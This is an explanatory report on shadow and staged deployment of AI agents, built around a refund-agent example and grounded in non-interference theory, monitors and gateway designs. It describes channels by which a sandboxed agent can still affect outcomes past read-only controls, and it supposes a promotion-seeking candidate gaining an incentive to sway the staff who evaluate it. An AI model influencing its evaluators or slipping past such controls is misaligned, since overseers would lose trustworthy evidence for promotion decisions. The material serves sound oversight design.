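# Non-interference in the staged deployment of AI systems: definitions, tests and common failure modes

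## What staged deployment is and why its first stages are meant to change nothing

Staged deployment means putting an AI system into use in steps, each of which gives the system more power to act. Typically, an organisation first runs the new system on real cases without acting on its outputs. Staff compare those outputs with the decisions people made, and the system may start to act only if its record is good. Hospitals, carmakers, web companies and air traffic authorities have worked this way, under different names.

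The *candidate* is the new system or version under observation. The *live process* is the people, older software, or both that make the actual decisions in the meantime. *Promotion* is the decision to move the candidate to a stage where it may do more. In a *shadow stage*, the candidate runs on real cases but nobody acts on its outputs; doctors call this a *silent trial*. The *protected outcomes* are the results that a shadow stage must not affect, such as a decision, a delay or a patient's treatment. *Non-interference* means that these outcomes have the same distribution whether or not the candidate runs, and whatever it outputs.

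Suppose a firm receives 10,000 refund requests a day, and its staff approve 1,000 of them (10%). The firm wants to hand this work to an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools to look up orders, write to customers and issue payments. For now, the agent runs alongside the staff. It receives the same requests and logs a decision on each. No clerk sees the log during the day, and no customer gets a message or a payment because of the agent's decisions.

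### The usual steps

Lists of stages differ in length and wording. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on systems that learn by trial and reward, gives six: evaluation on held-out scenarios, stress tests in a simulator, replay on a digital twin (a software copy of the real installation), shadow mode, a limited release and full deployment. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) starts later, with agents that advise people, and counts four degrees of autonomy from there. Laid end to end, such lists give roughly this ladder:

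| Stage | Who decides each case | What the candidate can change | In the refund firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Nobody: the cases are closed | Nothing | The agent works through last year's requests |
| Shadow stage | The live process | Nothing, if the separation holds | The agent's decisions on today's 10,000 requests go into a log |
| Advice to a human | A person who sees the candidate's output | The person's mind, and through it the decision | Staff see "approve" or "refuse" beside each request |
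| Action with approval | A person who accepts, edits or stops each proposed act | Which act is on the table, and how much effort it takes to refuse it | The agent prepares the refund and a clerk releases it |
| Action on a small share of cases | The candidate for its share, the live process for the rest | Outcomes within that share | The agent settles 100 requests a day (1%) alone |
| Full autonomy | The candidate, within rules that people set and audit | Anything its permissions allow | The agent settles all 10,000 and staff check a sample |

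Replay comes first because it takes few resources and is repeatable. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends keeping a growing set of known failures and rerunning it with fixed random seeds, pinned tool versions and frozen copies of the documents that the agent retrieves. A difference between two runs then most likely comes from the change to the candidate. But past cases become outdated, and they can make the task look easier than it is. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026), which describes software for hospital trials, points out that a model may depend on variables that look available in hindsight but are missing when it makes a prediction. Logged cases also contain few rare events, so the survey puts simulation, sandboxed tools and deliberate attacks on the agent between replay and the first live inputs.

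In the shadow stage the candidate meets today's cases. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which deals with updates to AI components in systems such as robots, runs the new version on the same live input as the active one and scores the gap between them as

Δ(t) = d(y_old(t), y_new(t)),

where y_old and y_new are the two outputs at time t and d is some measure of distance. For the refund firm, d could be 0 when agent and clerk reach the same decision and 1 when they do not. Its average over a day is then the disagreement rate.

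The candidate starts to affect outcomes when it moves from shadow to advice. In the "assisted" stage of *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, people keep the authority to decide. But a clerk who reads "approve" on the screen may approve a request that she would otherwise have refused, so the outcome now depends partly on the agent. With approval-gated action, the agent goes beyond advice and prepares the action itself. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording joint work by people and agents, calls this *trial* mode, in which outputs may go out but somebody reviews every one.

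Engineers call letting a system act on a small share of cases a *canary* release. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires such a release to have an explicit stopping rule, someone with the authority to stop it, and a limit on traffic, permissions or scope. The candidate must not modify itself during the release, because it would then no longer be the system that passed the earlier tests. If it fails, the previous configuration is restored.

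A canary rollout and an experiment both send a fraction of the traffic down a new path. *Shadow mode deployments*, an essay by the practitioner nlathia, distinguishes the two. A rollout widens as long as nothing breaks, while an experiment compares two variants and keeps the winner.

Few systems need every stage. According to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, an agent that only reads and summarises may need only a canary stage, while one that can modify records may need a shadow or approval-gated stage. The setting also matters. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, the same candidate may run fully in simulation, conditionally on a real robot, and not at all in a space it would share with people. An active version that misbehaves can also return to shadow status.

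### Two reasons for wanting no effect

The obvious reason for a shadow stage to change nothing is to avoid harm. Nobody yet knows how the candidate behaves on live cases, and the stage is meant to find out while somebody else remains in charge. In the silent trials that Campanella and colleagues describe, clinicians cannot see the predictions, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect any patient's care.

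The other reason is that a firm measuring a system against its staff's decisions needs those decisions to be independent of the system. Suppose the refund agent would approve 1,500 requests a day, including all 1,000 that the staff approve. If the staff can't see its recommendations, it disagrees with them on 500 of 10,000 requests, so the agreement rate is 95%. If they can see the recommendations and give way in half of the disputed cases, refunds rise to 1,250 a day and agreement rises to 97.5%, even though the agent is no better. The firm is then paying 250 extra refunds a day because of an untested system, and the higher agreement rate makes the problem harder to notice.

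In medicine, a model that predicts deterioration is useful if its signal comes before staff notice the problem themselves. If the signal prompts them to look, it changes when they notice, and nobody can tell how much earlier the model was than staff would have been without it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) therefore requires evaluators who measure this timing to establish that the model had no influence on care, or to keep a comparison in which nobody saw the signals.

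The two reasons usually support the same choice, but not always. Randomisation can protect the evidence without protecting everyone from the candidate. For example, *DEPLOYR* (2023), a framework for running models inside the medical record at Stanford, can randomise where a model's outputs go. This makes it possible to estimate the model's effects, but the patients on the receiving end are still exposed to it.

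In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors made each clinical decision in the usual way before putting their question to a hospital chatbot and reading its answer. This order protects the current patient from the chatbot's influence. It seems less certain to protect later patients, since clinicians learn from what they read, and an answer about one patient may influence a decision about another. The paper calls this a silent deployment, but it was silent only within each case, which is weaker than a trial in which the clinicians never see the output.

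### Where the practice came from

Air traffic control was an early user of the idea because traffic cannot be paused to try out new equipment. Control centres in Malmö and Copenhagen hosted a shadow-mode trial in May 2000. Later SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, planned to move controllers from airport towers to remote centres, where camera images replace the view from the window. Its *P06.09.03 Validation Strategy* specifies exercises in "shadow passive mode", in which the new system is "non-interfering" and plays no active part.

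A call for another SESAR demonstration, on the European Union's research portal CORDIS, distinguishes shadow mode from live trials. In shadow mode, the new system must process all the live radar, flight-plan and weather data without directly affecting traffic. Such an exercise could typically run on an operational system in a test mode, according to the call, which does not specify what the test and live operations would still share.

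Web companies adopted silent running for a different reason, to prepare for sudden demand. Facebook (2008) expected its chat service to go from zero to 70 million users almost overnight. Before the release, the company had ordinary Facebook pages connect to the chat servers, look up which friends were online and simulate sending messages, without showing anything on the screen. Its engineers called this a "dark launch". According to Adweek's *Facebook Chat*, the company then released the service in steps, first to employees, then to school networks, then to geographical networks and then to everyone.

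A dark launch of this kind has almost the opposite purpose to a shadow stage for an AI system. It was meant to put real traffic on the servers while users saw no chat window, and calling it "invisible to the user" never implied that nothing else would change.

Carmakers began to speak of shadow running in the 2010s. *How Tesla Is Rolling Out Self-Driving Cars* (Vanian, May 2016) reported that, according to the company's head of Autopilot, Tesla had wanted to test the technology thoroughly before introducing it and had begun "quietly" installing equipment. That October, Elon Musk told reporters that the self-driving system would run in shadow mode and gather data on the accidents it might have caused or avoided had it been in control. He hoped that regulators would let it act once there was enough of this data. A later letter from Tesla, which Automotive Testing Technology International quotes,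 describes features that run in the background "without actuating vehicle controls" while the company compares them with how its customers drive. This is Tesla's own account of its method, and it covers only one channel, the car's controls.

Hospitals adopted the practice for machine learning around the end of that decade. *An Overview and Case Study of the Clinical AI Model Development* (2020) describes "shadow inference", in which a model runs on live data without affecting clinical decisions. Its stated purposes are to test integration with other systems and to gather feedback. *DEPLOYR* describes a silent deployment before the "loud" one. A main use is to check that the data connections work properly when a model trained on one source will run on another. By 2026 the silent trial had become a recognised step between studies on old data and studies that change care. Campanella and colleagues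 cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. They also require the system to stay frozen throughout the trial, so that the record covers a single version.

### AI agents in 2026

Running a classifier in shadow mode is fairly simple. The essay *Shadow mode deployments* describes text classifiers meant to trigger automatic replies to customers. The team ran the classifiers on live conversations and logged their outputs without sending any replies. Staff checked a sample by hand, and within days the team knew the classifiers' precision (the share of flagged conversations that should have been flagged) and recall (the share of conversations that should have been flagged and were).

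Keeping an agent from changing anything is harder, because its output is a series of actions. It reads a record, calls a service, and chooses its next step based on the result. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* therefore defines shadow mode for agents as running on real inputs, with no writes to outside systems, no irreversible actions, and an audit of the agent's trace. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow mode "the most important discipline" in its 90-day plan for a first agent. It expects shadow mode to reveal faults such as missing data, fragile connections between systems, and correction work that employees had been doing unnoticed. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes the same order, with shadow deployment for high-risk uses and limited rollouts with stopping criteria fixed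 in advance.

The terminology is not yet standardized. In CHAP's *shadow* mode, the system records an agent's output and delivers it to no one. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance for agents that work on code repositories, uses "staged" mode for a preview of proposed changes and "shadow evaluation" for a test in which the agent actually writes, but to a disposable target away from production. The test uses real writes because a preview shows what the agent would do but not whether the writing itself works, for instance when two runs collide. A report that an agent "passed shadow evaluation" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which kind of test was used.

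These schemes leave more to the user on promotion than on any other step. Shahid and colleagues sketch a rule that requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents, no policy violations, a limit on how often people overrule the agent, and a human signature. They do not set the numbers because, they argue, acceptable risk differs from field to field. That is reasonable, but it makes promotion depend heavily on the record from the shadow stage.

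Even if the refund firm blocks the agent's payments and messages, that record may still be unreliable. The agent and the staff may have a *shared dependency*, such as an order database that responds more slowly to the staff while the agent is also querying it. The agent may work from *time-shifted state*. If it reads an order an hour after the clerk's decision, the order may already show the refund that the agent is supposed to judge. The firm may also promote the agent on *self-generated evidence*, for example by letting it grade the cases on which it and the staff disagreed.

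## What it means to run without affecting outcomes

The term "non-interference" comes from computer security. Armed forces wanted people with different clearances to share a computer without secret material reaching anyone who was not cleared to see it. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a precise definition of this requirement. Suppose the cleared users are "high" and everyone else is "low". If we take any run of the computer, delete everything the high users did, and run the rest again, the low users must see exactly what they saw the first time.

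Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes the condition as an equation. A machine starts in state s₀, receives a sequence of actions α, and then receives one more action a from a low user:

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α)), a)

Here run(s₀, α) is the state the machine reaches after α, purge(α) is α without the high users' actions, and the output is what the low user gets in response to a. The equation must hold for every α and every low action a.

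For the refund firm, let the agent be the high user and let the customers and clerks be low. A short run might look like this:

1. A customer asks for a refund on order 17 (low).
2. The agent opens order 17 (high).
3. The agent logs "refuse" (high).
4. A clerk opens order 17 (low).

Lines 1 to 3 are α and line 4 is a. Purging α leaves only line 1. If the clerk's screen looks the same after line 1 alone as after all three lines, this run is no evidence against the system. If the agent's "refuse" shows up as a flag on the order, the condition fails because of line 3. Just reading an order can also interfere, because the condition can fail on line 2 if the software shows the clerk when each order was last opened.

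### Protecting outcomes instead of secrets

The refund firm wants to stop an untrusted agent from changing what its clerks do, not to keep a secret from them. Security researchers call this aim *integrity*. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes integrity and confidentiality as dual versions of non-interference. The equation is the same for both, but for integrity "high" means untrusted instead of secret.

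The condition applies in only one direction. What the clerks see and do must not depend on the agent, but the agent has to read every request the clerks read for the comparison to be meaningful.

### Chance and cause

Clerks get tired and customers phone at different moments, so two days with the same requests would not end in identical outcomes even without an agent. The condition therefore has to compare probability distributions. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, give such a version. Write i for a sequence of inputs, Q(i) for the distribution of outputs that it leads to, and "|L" for the low part of either. Then there is no interference from high to low if, for all input sequences i₁ and i₂,

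i₁|L = i₂|L implies Q(i₁)|L = Q(i₂)|L.

In words, if two input sequences differ only in their high part, the low outputs have the same distribution. (The printed definitions name the direction as "from L to H", but the condition itself, and the theorems built on it, concern flow from H to L.)

Requiring only that the same outcomes remain possible is too weak, because an agent can change how likely each outcome is without ruling any out. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing fixing which of the three it will be. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is. Now imagine a clerk who randomly chooses a third of requests to approve outright and a third to refuse outright, and copies the agent's recommendation on the rest. Either decision is possible whatever the agent recommends, but the agent still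 has a large effect, because the chance of approval is 2/3 when it recommends approval and 1/3 when it recommends refusal.

Clarkson and Schneider also point out that a system that always outputs the secret does only what the first system in their example could have done. By the usual standards of software development, it is therefore a legitimate implementation of the first system, yet it leaks the secret. A firm that checks only what its design permits may find that the finished software, which settles choices the design left open, no longer has the property.

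One would also expect equal distributions if the high inputs had no *causal* effect on the low outputs. Researchers had tried to bring causes into this area before, and McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, found their proper treatment "very tricky". Tschantz and colleagues prove that the two conditions correspond exactly, using structural equation models, a standard formalism for causes in the sciences. Such a model has a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of others. An intervention that sets X to x, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X := x and leaves the other equations unchanged. X has an effect on Y, with Z held at z, if there are two values x₁ and x₂ such that do(X = x₁) and do(X = x₂) give different distributions of Y.

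Their Theorem 3 then states that a system has probabilistic interference if and only if the high inputs affect the low outputs under some fixed sequence of low inputs. This turns a question about computer security into one about cause and effect, for which experimenters already have methods.

The word "set" matters because an agent's outputs can be strongly associated with outcomes without affecting them. The refund agent described earlier would approve 1,500 requests a day, including all 1,000 that the staff approve. The staff therefore approve two in three of the requests it would approve and none of those it would refuse. This association exists even though no clerk has seen the agent's outputs, because the agent and the clerks read the same orders. To find an effect, one would have to set the agent's output to a different value while leaving the request as it is, and see whether the clerk's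 decision changes.

### A working definition

Applied to a shadow stage, the theorem suggests the following definition. Let C be what the candidate outputs, with "switched off" as one of its values. Let L be all other input to the process, such as the requests that arrive and the staff on duty. The candidate does not interfere if, for every protected outcome Y up to a stated time, every pair of values c₁ and c₂, and every l,

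P(Y | do(C = c₁), L = l) = P(Y | do(C = c₂), L = l).

C ranges over everything the candidate *may* output, a much larger set than what it has output so far. For an agent, this includes the calls it might make to other services, the number of records it might open and the size of the files it might write. An agent that has logged a million short decisions without trouble may still fail to meet the definition if a very long one would fill a disk that the clerks' software also uses.

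Because "switched off" is among the values, it is enough to compare each possible output with the candidate being switched off. If each output gives the same distribution as switching the candidate off, all the outputs give the same distribution. This is the same comparison as in the purge, since deleting the candidate's actions from a run amounts to switching it off.

Tschantz and colleagues hold the low inputs fixed by intervention, but a firm can't make its customers send the same requests twice, so the working definition only compares situations in which L happens to be the same. This comparison is valid only if the candidate cannot affect L. Suppose the firm's order software consults an outside fraud-scoring service, and every lookup slightly raises a customer's score. The agent's lookups then raise the scores that the clerks see. An evaluator who counts the scores as "other input" and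 compares only days with equal scores will find no effect, because the comparison excludes any difference in scores that the agent caused.

Tschantz and colleagues meet the same difficulty when they study advertising on Google. Google may pass information about a user to an advertiser, which then changes what it sends to Google and so changes the adverts the user sees. Google and the advertiser together interfere, even though Google alone doesn't. They therefore study the larger system, so that messages between its parts no longer count as inputs. The refund firm would likewise treat the fraud service, the clerks and the customers' replies as part of the live process, and keep in L only what comes from outside all of them.

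A candidate can satisfy the definition either because nothing leads from it to the outcome or because something does and the effects cancel. The first way is more reliable. Zhang and colleagues point out that two variables connected by a causal path can still be statistically independent if the effects happen to cancel. For example, a leak from the agent's log might lead clerks to approve 40 extra refunds a day, while a slower database means they get through fewer requests and approve 40 fewer. The daily total stays around 1,000, but different customers get refunds, and the 40 extra refunds appear in the total as soon as somebody speeds up the database.

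Zhang and colleagues study the more reliable case, in which the structure alone rules out a dependence. They draw the variables as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and use the standard *d-separation* criterion to decide whether every route between two variables is blocked. Their main result, checked with a proof assistant, is that d-separation is equivalent to a definition, modelled on non-interference, of whether changes in one variable can propagate to another. This definition needs no assumptions about probabilities, so a firm that can defend its graph can reason from the arrows without knowing how strong any effect is. The result does not help if the graph lacks an arrow, which is usually the problem in a shadow stage, where the missing arrow may represent a dependence through a cache, a shared disk or a fraud score.

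### Content effects and load effects

A *content effect* is a change in a protected outcome caused by what the candidate outputs. In the definition, it appears as a difference in the outcome between two values of C, both with the candidate running. A *load effect* is a change in a protected outcome caused by running the candidate at all, whatever it outputs. It appears as a difference in the outcome between "switched off" and running with a blank output.

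Suppose a clerk waits 2.0 seconds for an order to open when the agent is off. When the agent runs and opens each order once, the wait is 2.3 seconds. If the agent also decides to read each customer's whole history, the wait rises to 2.9 seconds. The first 0.3 seconds are a load effect, and over 10,000 requests a day with one lookup each, they add 50 minutes to the clerks' total waiting time. The other 0.6 seconds arise in the same database but are a content effect, because they depend on what the agent chose to do. This distinction hardly matters for ordinary classifiers, which do much the same work on every case.

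The classical definition does not cover the first kind. Its machine runs in steps that have no duration, so a clerk who waits nine seconds and one who waits two receive the same output. Security researchers did know that load could carry information. Lecture slides from the University of Oregon on Lampson's 1973 note about confining untrusted programs give "a service's effect on the system load" as an example of a covert channel, a channel not intended for communication. But a delay harms the clerk even if no spy decodes a signal from it.

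The difference affects what a firm should do, because hiding the agent's log from the clerks blocks the most obvious content effect but does not change the load effect.

### Which outcomes, for how long, and how much

A running candidate uses electricity, fills a log and occupies the people who evaluate it, so a requirement that it change nothing would rule out every shadow stage. The requirement therefore needs a precise list of the outcomes that count. The word "directly" in the European air traffic call, for example, is too vague to settle whether a slowdown in a controller's radar display would count.

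The refund firm might begin with a list like this:

| Protected outcome | Period covered | Largest change accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that clerks approve | Each day of the stage | 0.1 percentage points (10 requests a day) |
| Time a customer waits for a decision | From request to reply | 1 minute on average, and no additional waits of over 24 hours |
| Payments that no clerk released | The whole stage | None |

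Whether a deployment meets the definition can depend on the period considered. The hospital chatbot study, in which clinicians made each decision before reading the chatbot's answer, might meet it for one day's treatment but not for a month's.

The period without influence also has to end, since outcomes are supposed to depend on the agent after promotion. Ordinary non-interference forbids influence even through an intermediary, which is too strict for many real systems. An encryption device, for example, must let messages pass from its secret side to the public network, but only through the encryption unit or, for addresses, a supervised bypass. Rushby's report builds on a definition by Haigh and Young that permits influence only through named intermediaries. In a shadow stage, the promotion decision is the one permitted intermediary. If the people who read the agent's record to prepare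 that decision also handle refunds, they become a second, unapproved intermediary.

The last column of the table gives the *equivalence margin*, the largest change that the firm will accept as no change. The firm needs a margin because no test can show that outcomes are exactly equal, and it has to set the margin before looking at the results. A difference of ten approvals a day comes to 3,650 refunds over a year, but it is hard to see in the daily totals. If requests are independent and clerks approve 10% of 10,000 a day, the daily total varies by about 30 from chance alone.

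Averages can hide large effects on a small share of requests. The definition requires equality for every l, and ten extra approvals a day might all fall among 200 requests from one country, raising the approval rate there by 5 percentage points. Similarly, if one lookup in 1,000 hangs for an extra minute, the average waiting time rises by only 0.06 seconds, so the second row of the table also limits long waits.

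The accepted change in the number of payments made without a clerk's release is zero. No number of days without such a payment can prove that the change is zero, so the firm would have to rely on how it built the system, for instance on the fact that the agent has no route to the payment service.

### Why no single log can show it

Many safety requirements, such as "The agent never sends a payment after reading an order," apply to each run separately. A system satisfies such a requirement if every possible run does, and a log of one violation is enough to show that it doesn't. Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of requirement a *trace property*, where a trace is the sequence of states in one run.

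Whether a run satisfies non-interference depends on what happens in other runs. The firm's log may record that a clerk opened order 17, waited nine seconds and approved the refund. It doesn't show how long she would have waited, or what she would have decided, with the agent off. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on whole sets of runs a *hyperproperty*. Their examples include both non-interference and average response time over all runs, so load effects need a comparison between runs, just as content effects do.

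In a deterministic system, two runs with the same low inputs but different low outputs are enough to refute non-interference. If the system's behavior is partly random, evaluators need to repeat each run many times. Tschantz and colleagues also prove that observing a system from outside can never establish with certainty whether non-interference holds, so any such test yields a statistical conclusion.

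Engineers who have the code can try to prove non-interference. One method, *self-composition*, joins the program to a copy of itself with all the variables renamed. The engineers give both copies the same low inputs and arbitrary high inputs, then try to prove that the low results always agree. This turns a comparison of two runs of the original program into a property of one run of the combined program, which ordinary verification tools can check.

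Rushby presents another method, the "unwinding theorem", which reduces the matter to single steps. Think of the low user's *view* as the part of the system's state that the user can tell apart. Three conditions together guarantee non-interference:

- what the low user gets back depends only on that view;
- a high action never changes the view;
- if two states look alike to the low user, they still look alike after the same action.

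These proofs cover only what the model of the system includes. Rushby's model has no clock, so a proof in it would not rule out interference through the slow database. The refund firm's live process also consists largely of clerks, and nobody can copy or restart them or describe their behavior in equations.

### Combining parts that are safe alone

Checking the order database, the cache, the clerks' software and the agent's sandbox separately may not be enough, because parts that each satisfy non-interference can violate it when combined. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) prove that non-interference is preserved if the connections contain no feedback, meaning that nothing a part sends out can return to it. With feedback, preserving non-interference requires a special method of composition. The fraud-scoring service introduces feedback because the order software sends out a lookup and gets back an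 altered score.

The weaker versions that tools can check in practice are even less robust. Several well-known tools enforce a "progress-insensitive" version, which ignores what an observer might learn from whether a program keeps going or gets stuck. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two systems can each satisfy this version and yet be insecure when they run in parallel.

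Something similar could easily happen in the refund firm. Suppose the order database always returns the correct record, however busy the agent keeps it, so it passes a check that ignores delay. The clerks' software receives nothing from the agent, so it passes too. But if the database takes more than five seconds to respond, the software shows the copy it saved the night before. On a busy afternoon, the agent's queries push the delay past five seconds, and a clerk makes a decision using the old copy of the order. The database's check did not cover the delay the agent caused, and that delay changed what the software showed the clerk.

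The firm therefore needs at least one check of the whole arrangement, including the people, as it will run. Certificates for the parts are useful mainly for finding the cause when that check fails.

### Why blocked permissions and good incentives are not enough

The most common safeguard in a shadow stage is to give the candidate no permission to act. Compliance with permissions is a trace property, since one can check each operation in a log against a list of rights. Rushby shows that such rules guarantee non-interference if they accurately describe what each user can observe and alter, and if the high user cannot alter anything observable by a low user from whom it must be kept apart.

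That second requirement is much stronger than "read-only access". An agent that can only read the orders may still change the record of when they were last opened, the contents of a cache, the length of a queue or a counter that limits requests per minute. If the clerks' work depends on any of these, the agent can affect it without exceeding its read-only access.

An agent can affect outcomes through the permission system itself. Rushby notes this weakness in Bell and La Padula's influential early model of military security, which placed no constraint on information flowing through the tables that held the access rules. Suppose that at the refund firm, three refused attempts to issue a payment lock the customer's account. The agent tries three times, the software refuses each time, and the clerk then finds the account locked. The customer's refund is late because of the agent, even though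 every control worked as intended.

A candidate can affect outcomes even if it has no reason to influence anyone. An agent trained only to predict what clerks decide appears to gain nothing by changing their minds, which makes some harmful outputs less likely. But load effects require no motive, and the definition covers all the outputs the candidate may produce, including those it has no reason to produce.

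Even a candidate with a strong incentive to influence the clerks does not interfere if nothing it outputs can reach them. The concern is a candidate that has both the incentive and a way to reach them. A shadow stage can create the incentive. If the firm promotes the candidate for agreeing with its clerks, and training has led the candidate to seek promotion, it benefits when the clerks copy it.

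## How a running candidate is kept from acting

Flight software engineers faced a similar problem before there were AI agents. They wanted to add *monitors*, small programs that watch the flight software for faults, without disturbing it. Perez, Dedden and Goodloe (2020) recall in *Copilot 3* that NASA commissioned research on such monitors in 2008, and that a survey found most existing tools unsuitable for aircraft. A slow or faulty monitor could affect other systems on board and endanger the flight.

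The project produced Copilot, a language for writing monitors that is unrelated to the coding assistant of the same name. In *Copilot*, Pike, Goodloe and colleagues (2010) set four rules for these monitors. A monitor must not change what the observed program does, unless it detects a failure. It must not alter the program's schedule. It should leave the source code alone, so that the program is easier to recertify, and it should add as little size, weight and power consumption as possible. In this report's terms, the first rule excludes content effects, and the second excludes delay, which is a load effect.

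A Copilot monitor runs as a separate task in time slices that the monitored program leaves free, and reads the program's variables at fixed moments. It needs a fixed amount of time and memory, so engineers can reserve both in advance. Many other tools inserted their checks into the monitored program, but Pike and colleagues rejected this because inserted code changes the program's timing, perhaps unpredictably.

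Reading a program's variables from outside makes the monitor less reliable. Suppose a variable should repeat the values 0, 1, 1. A monitor that reads at the wrong moment can miss the second 0, record 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and report a fault that never happened. Pike and colleagues avoid this by giving the monitor and the monitored program the same clock and a fixed schedule. A shadow stage has a similar trade-off, because the less the candidate requires from the live process, the harder it is to ensure that both receive the same input.

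The builders also had to show that their monitors were harmless. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) describes a test that compared how often a drone's components ran with and without a monitor during simulated flights. The monitor was fast enough in ordinary operation, but a simulated burst of data slightly affected the timing. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), a team at NASA's Langley Research Center that wanted to fly Copilot monitors in drones relied on a proof that the generated code was correct and on tests that the monitors would not crash or exceed their time and memory limits. Nobody can give a similar proof for an agent built on a language model, because its running time and next action vary from case to case, so its builders have to impose limits from outside the agent.

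### One refund request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks for a $40 refund on order 17 because a lamp arrived broken. A clerk will decide the case, and the refund agent will work on it in a shadow stage.

The firm's software starts by copying the request for the agent. If it makes the copy before passing the request on, the clerk has to wait for the copy, and a fault in the copying could lose the request. Reading from a record that the live process already writes is safer. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes this arrangement for an aircraft monitor, which can listen on the data connection to the flight logger without requiring the controller to send anything extra. The copied request may also include a link that confirms a return with one click, in which case an agent that can open links can change the order without using any of the firm's tools. The firm can replace the link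 with a dummy, but then the agent and the clerk see slightly different requests.

Next, the agent runs in a container, a closed-off software environment. Apart from load, the main danger is access to passwords and keys. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), on the security of its agent workflows, explains that access tokens limit what each component can do to the outside world, and that the configuration determines which container receives which token. The refund firm should likewise keep the payment service key out of the agent's container, which is much stronger protection than telling the agent not to use it.

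The agent then asks to open order 17, look up the customer's earlier refunds and pay $40. A *gateway*, a program between the agent and the firm's services, receives these calls, lets the two lookups through and stops the payment. This works only if the firm has correctly separated tools that only read data from tools that change it. A tool called "check eligibility" may sound like a lookup but open a new case in the order system. The gateway should therefore let through only calls on an approved list. It should also answer the payment call itself instead of forwarding it, because the attempt could lock the customer's account even if the payment service refused it.

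The agent's proposed refund goes into a log, which could influence the clerks if they or their software can read it. *Shadow Deployment*, the documentation for the transaction-rules program ezrules, describes a separate store for shadow results and a separate permission to view them. In nlathia's example of customer-support classifiers, tasks for checking the classifiers' decisions appeared in the company's internal tools. The refund firm could do the same, but a clerk should not be asked to check the agent's decision on a request she is still working on.

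When the shadow run raises an error, ezrules suppresses it so that it cannot affect the live answer, but the log then has no result for that case. The ezrules documentation advises comparing the number of results with the number of events. Suppose the refund agent would disagree with the staff on 500 of 10,000 requests, but crashes on 300 of those 500. The agreement rate among the remaining 9,700 is about 98%, although it would have been 95% without the crashes.

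Weeks later, the firm matches the log with what happened. For example, the clerk may have refused the refund and a supervisor paid it after the customer complained. GitHub recommends saving the prediction when the agent makes it, since a later reconstruction may be wrong, and recording whether each correction came from a person or from software. The firm should do the matching in a separate database, because if it writes "agent: approve" into the order record, the supervisor who handles the complaint will see it.

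### Five designs

The simplest design runs the candidate and discards its output. ezrules evaluates every transaction under the current rules and the candidate rules, but returns only the current rules' result.

Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026), in *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, apply this design to teams of agents. When one agent is overloaded, their system proposes to divide its tools between two new agents. The old and new arrangements both work on the next five tasks, but only the old one answers the user. A language model grades the results. The new arrangement takes over if it succeeds at least as often as the old one and is either faster or exposes less sensitive data. Otherwise the system discards it and waits at least five minutes before trying again.

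Sidik and colleagues report that a shadow run doubles the number of model calls for five tasks, which users do not notice. Their algorithm withholds the new team's answer but has no step to stop that team's tools from writing. Their main experiments could not have exposed this problem because the tools were stand-ins that returned fixed outputs and changed nothing. A smaller test used real Python files, each with one bug, and both arrangements succeeded in all 15 of their trials, but the test ran them separately. If they had shared a file in a shadow run, the old team could have fixed the bug first and left the new team nothing to repair.

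A second design gives the candidate read-only tools. GitHub (2026) put its agent workflows into public preview in June with read-only permissions as the default. The rule in GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) is that the agent's permissions and the set of write permissions must have no member in common:

permissions(agent) ∩ {write permissions} = ∅

Read-only access protects the repository even if somebody has hidden malicious instructions in a text the agent reads. However, an agent that can only read cannot complete its task normally. When its payment call fails, it may give up or try another route, and the log then records how it handles errors instead of how it handles refunds.

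Recording proposed writes avoids much of this problem. In GitHub's system, the agent calls a tool such as "create issue" (an issue is an entry in a project's list of tasks and faults). The gateway checks the form of the call and adds it to a file. A separate job, which has write permission but no direct contact with the agent, later reads the file, enforces limits and carries out the writes. In *staged* mode, this job skips the writes and shows a preview. The agent can therefore use the same tools before and after promotion.

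GitHub's *Staged Mode* also shows two ways a preview run can still take real actions. First, users can stage some types of output and leave others live, so an agent whose code changes appear only as previews may still post real comments. Second, if a firm adds its own job, for instance to send chat messages, that job receives a flag indicating that staged mode is on, but its author has to write the code that checks the flag. Without that check, a preview run sends real messages. The firm can guard against this by withholding the chat password from the job until promotion.

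A team can let the candidate make real writes to a safe copy of the system, which GitHub calls "shadow evaluation", to test what a preview cannot, such as permissions and the removal of duplicates. The refund firm could give the agent a copy of the payment system that moves no money, and might discover that the agent pays order 17 twice if the first payment takes too long to confirm. The copy needs its own barriers, because if it can still email customers at their real addresses, the customer will receive a receipt for a refund that nobody made.

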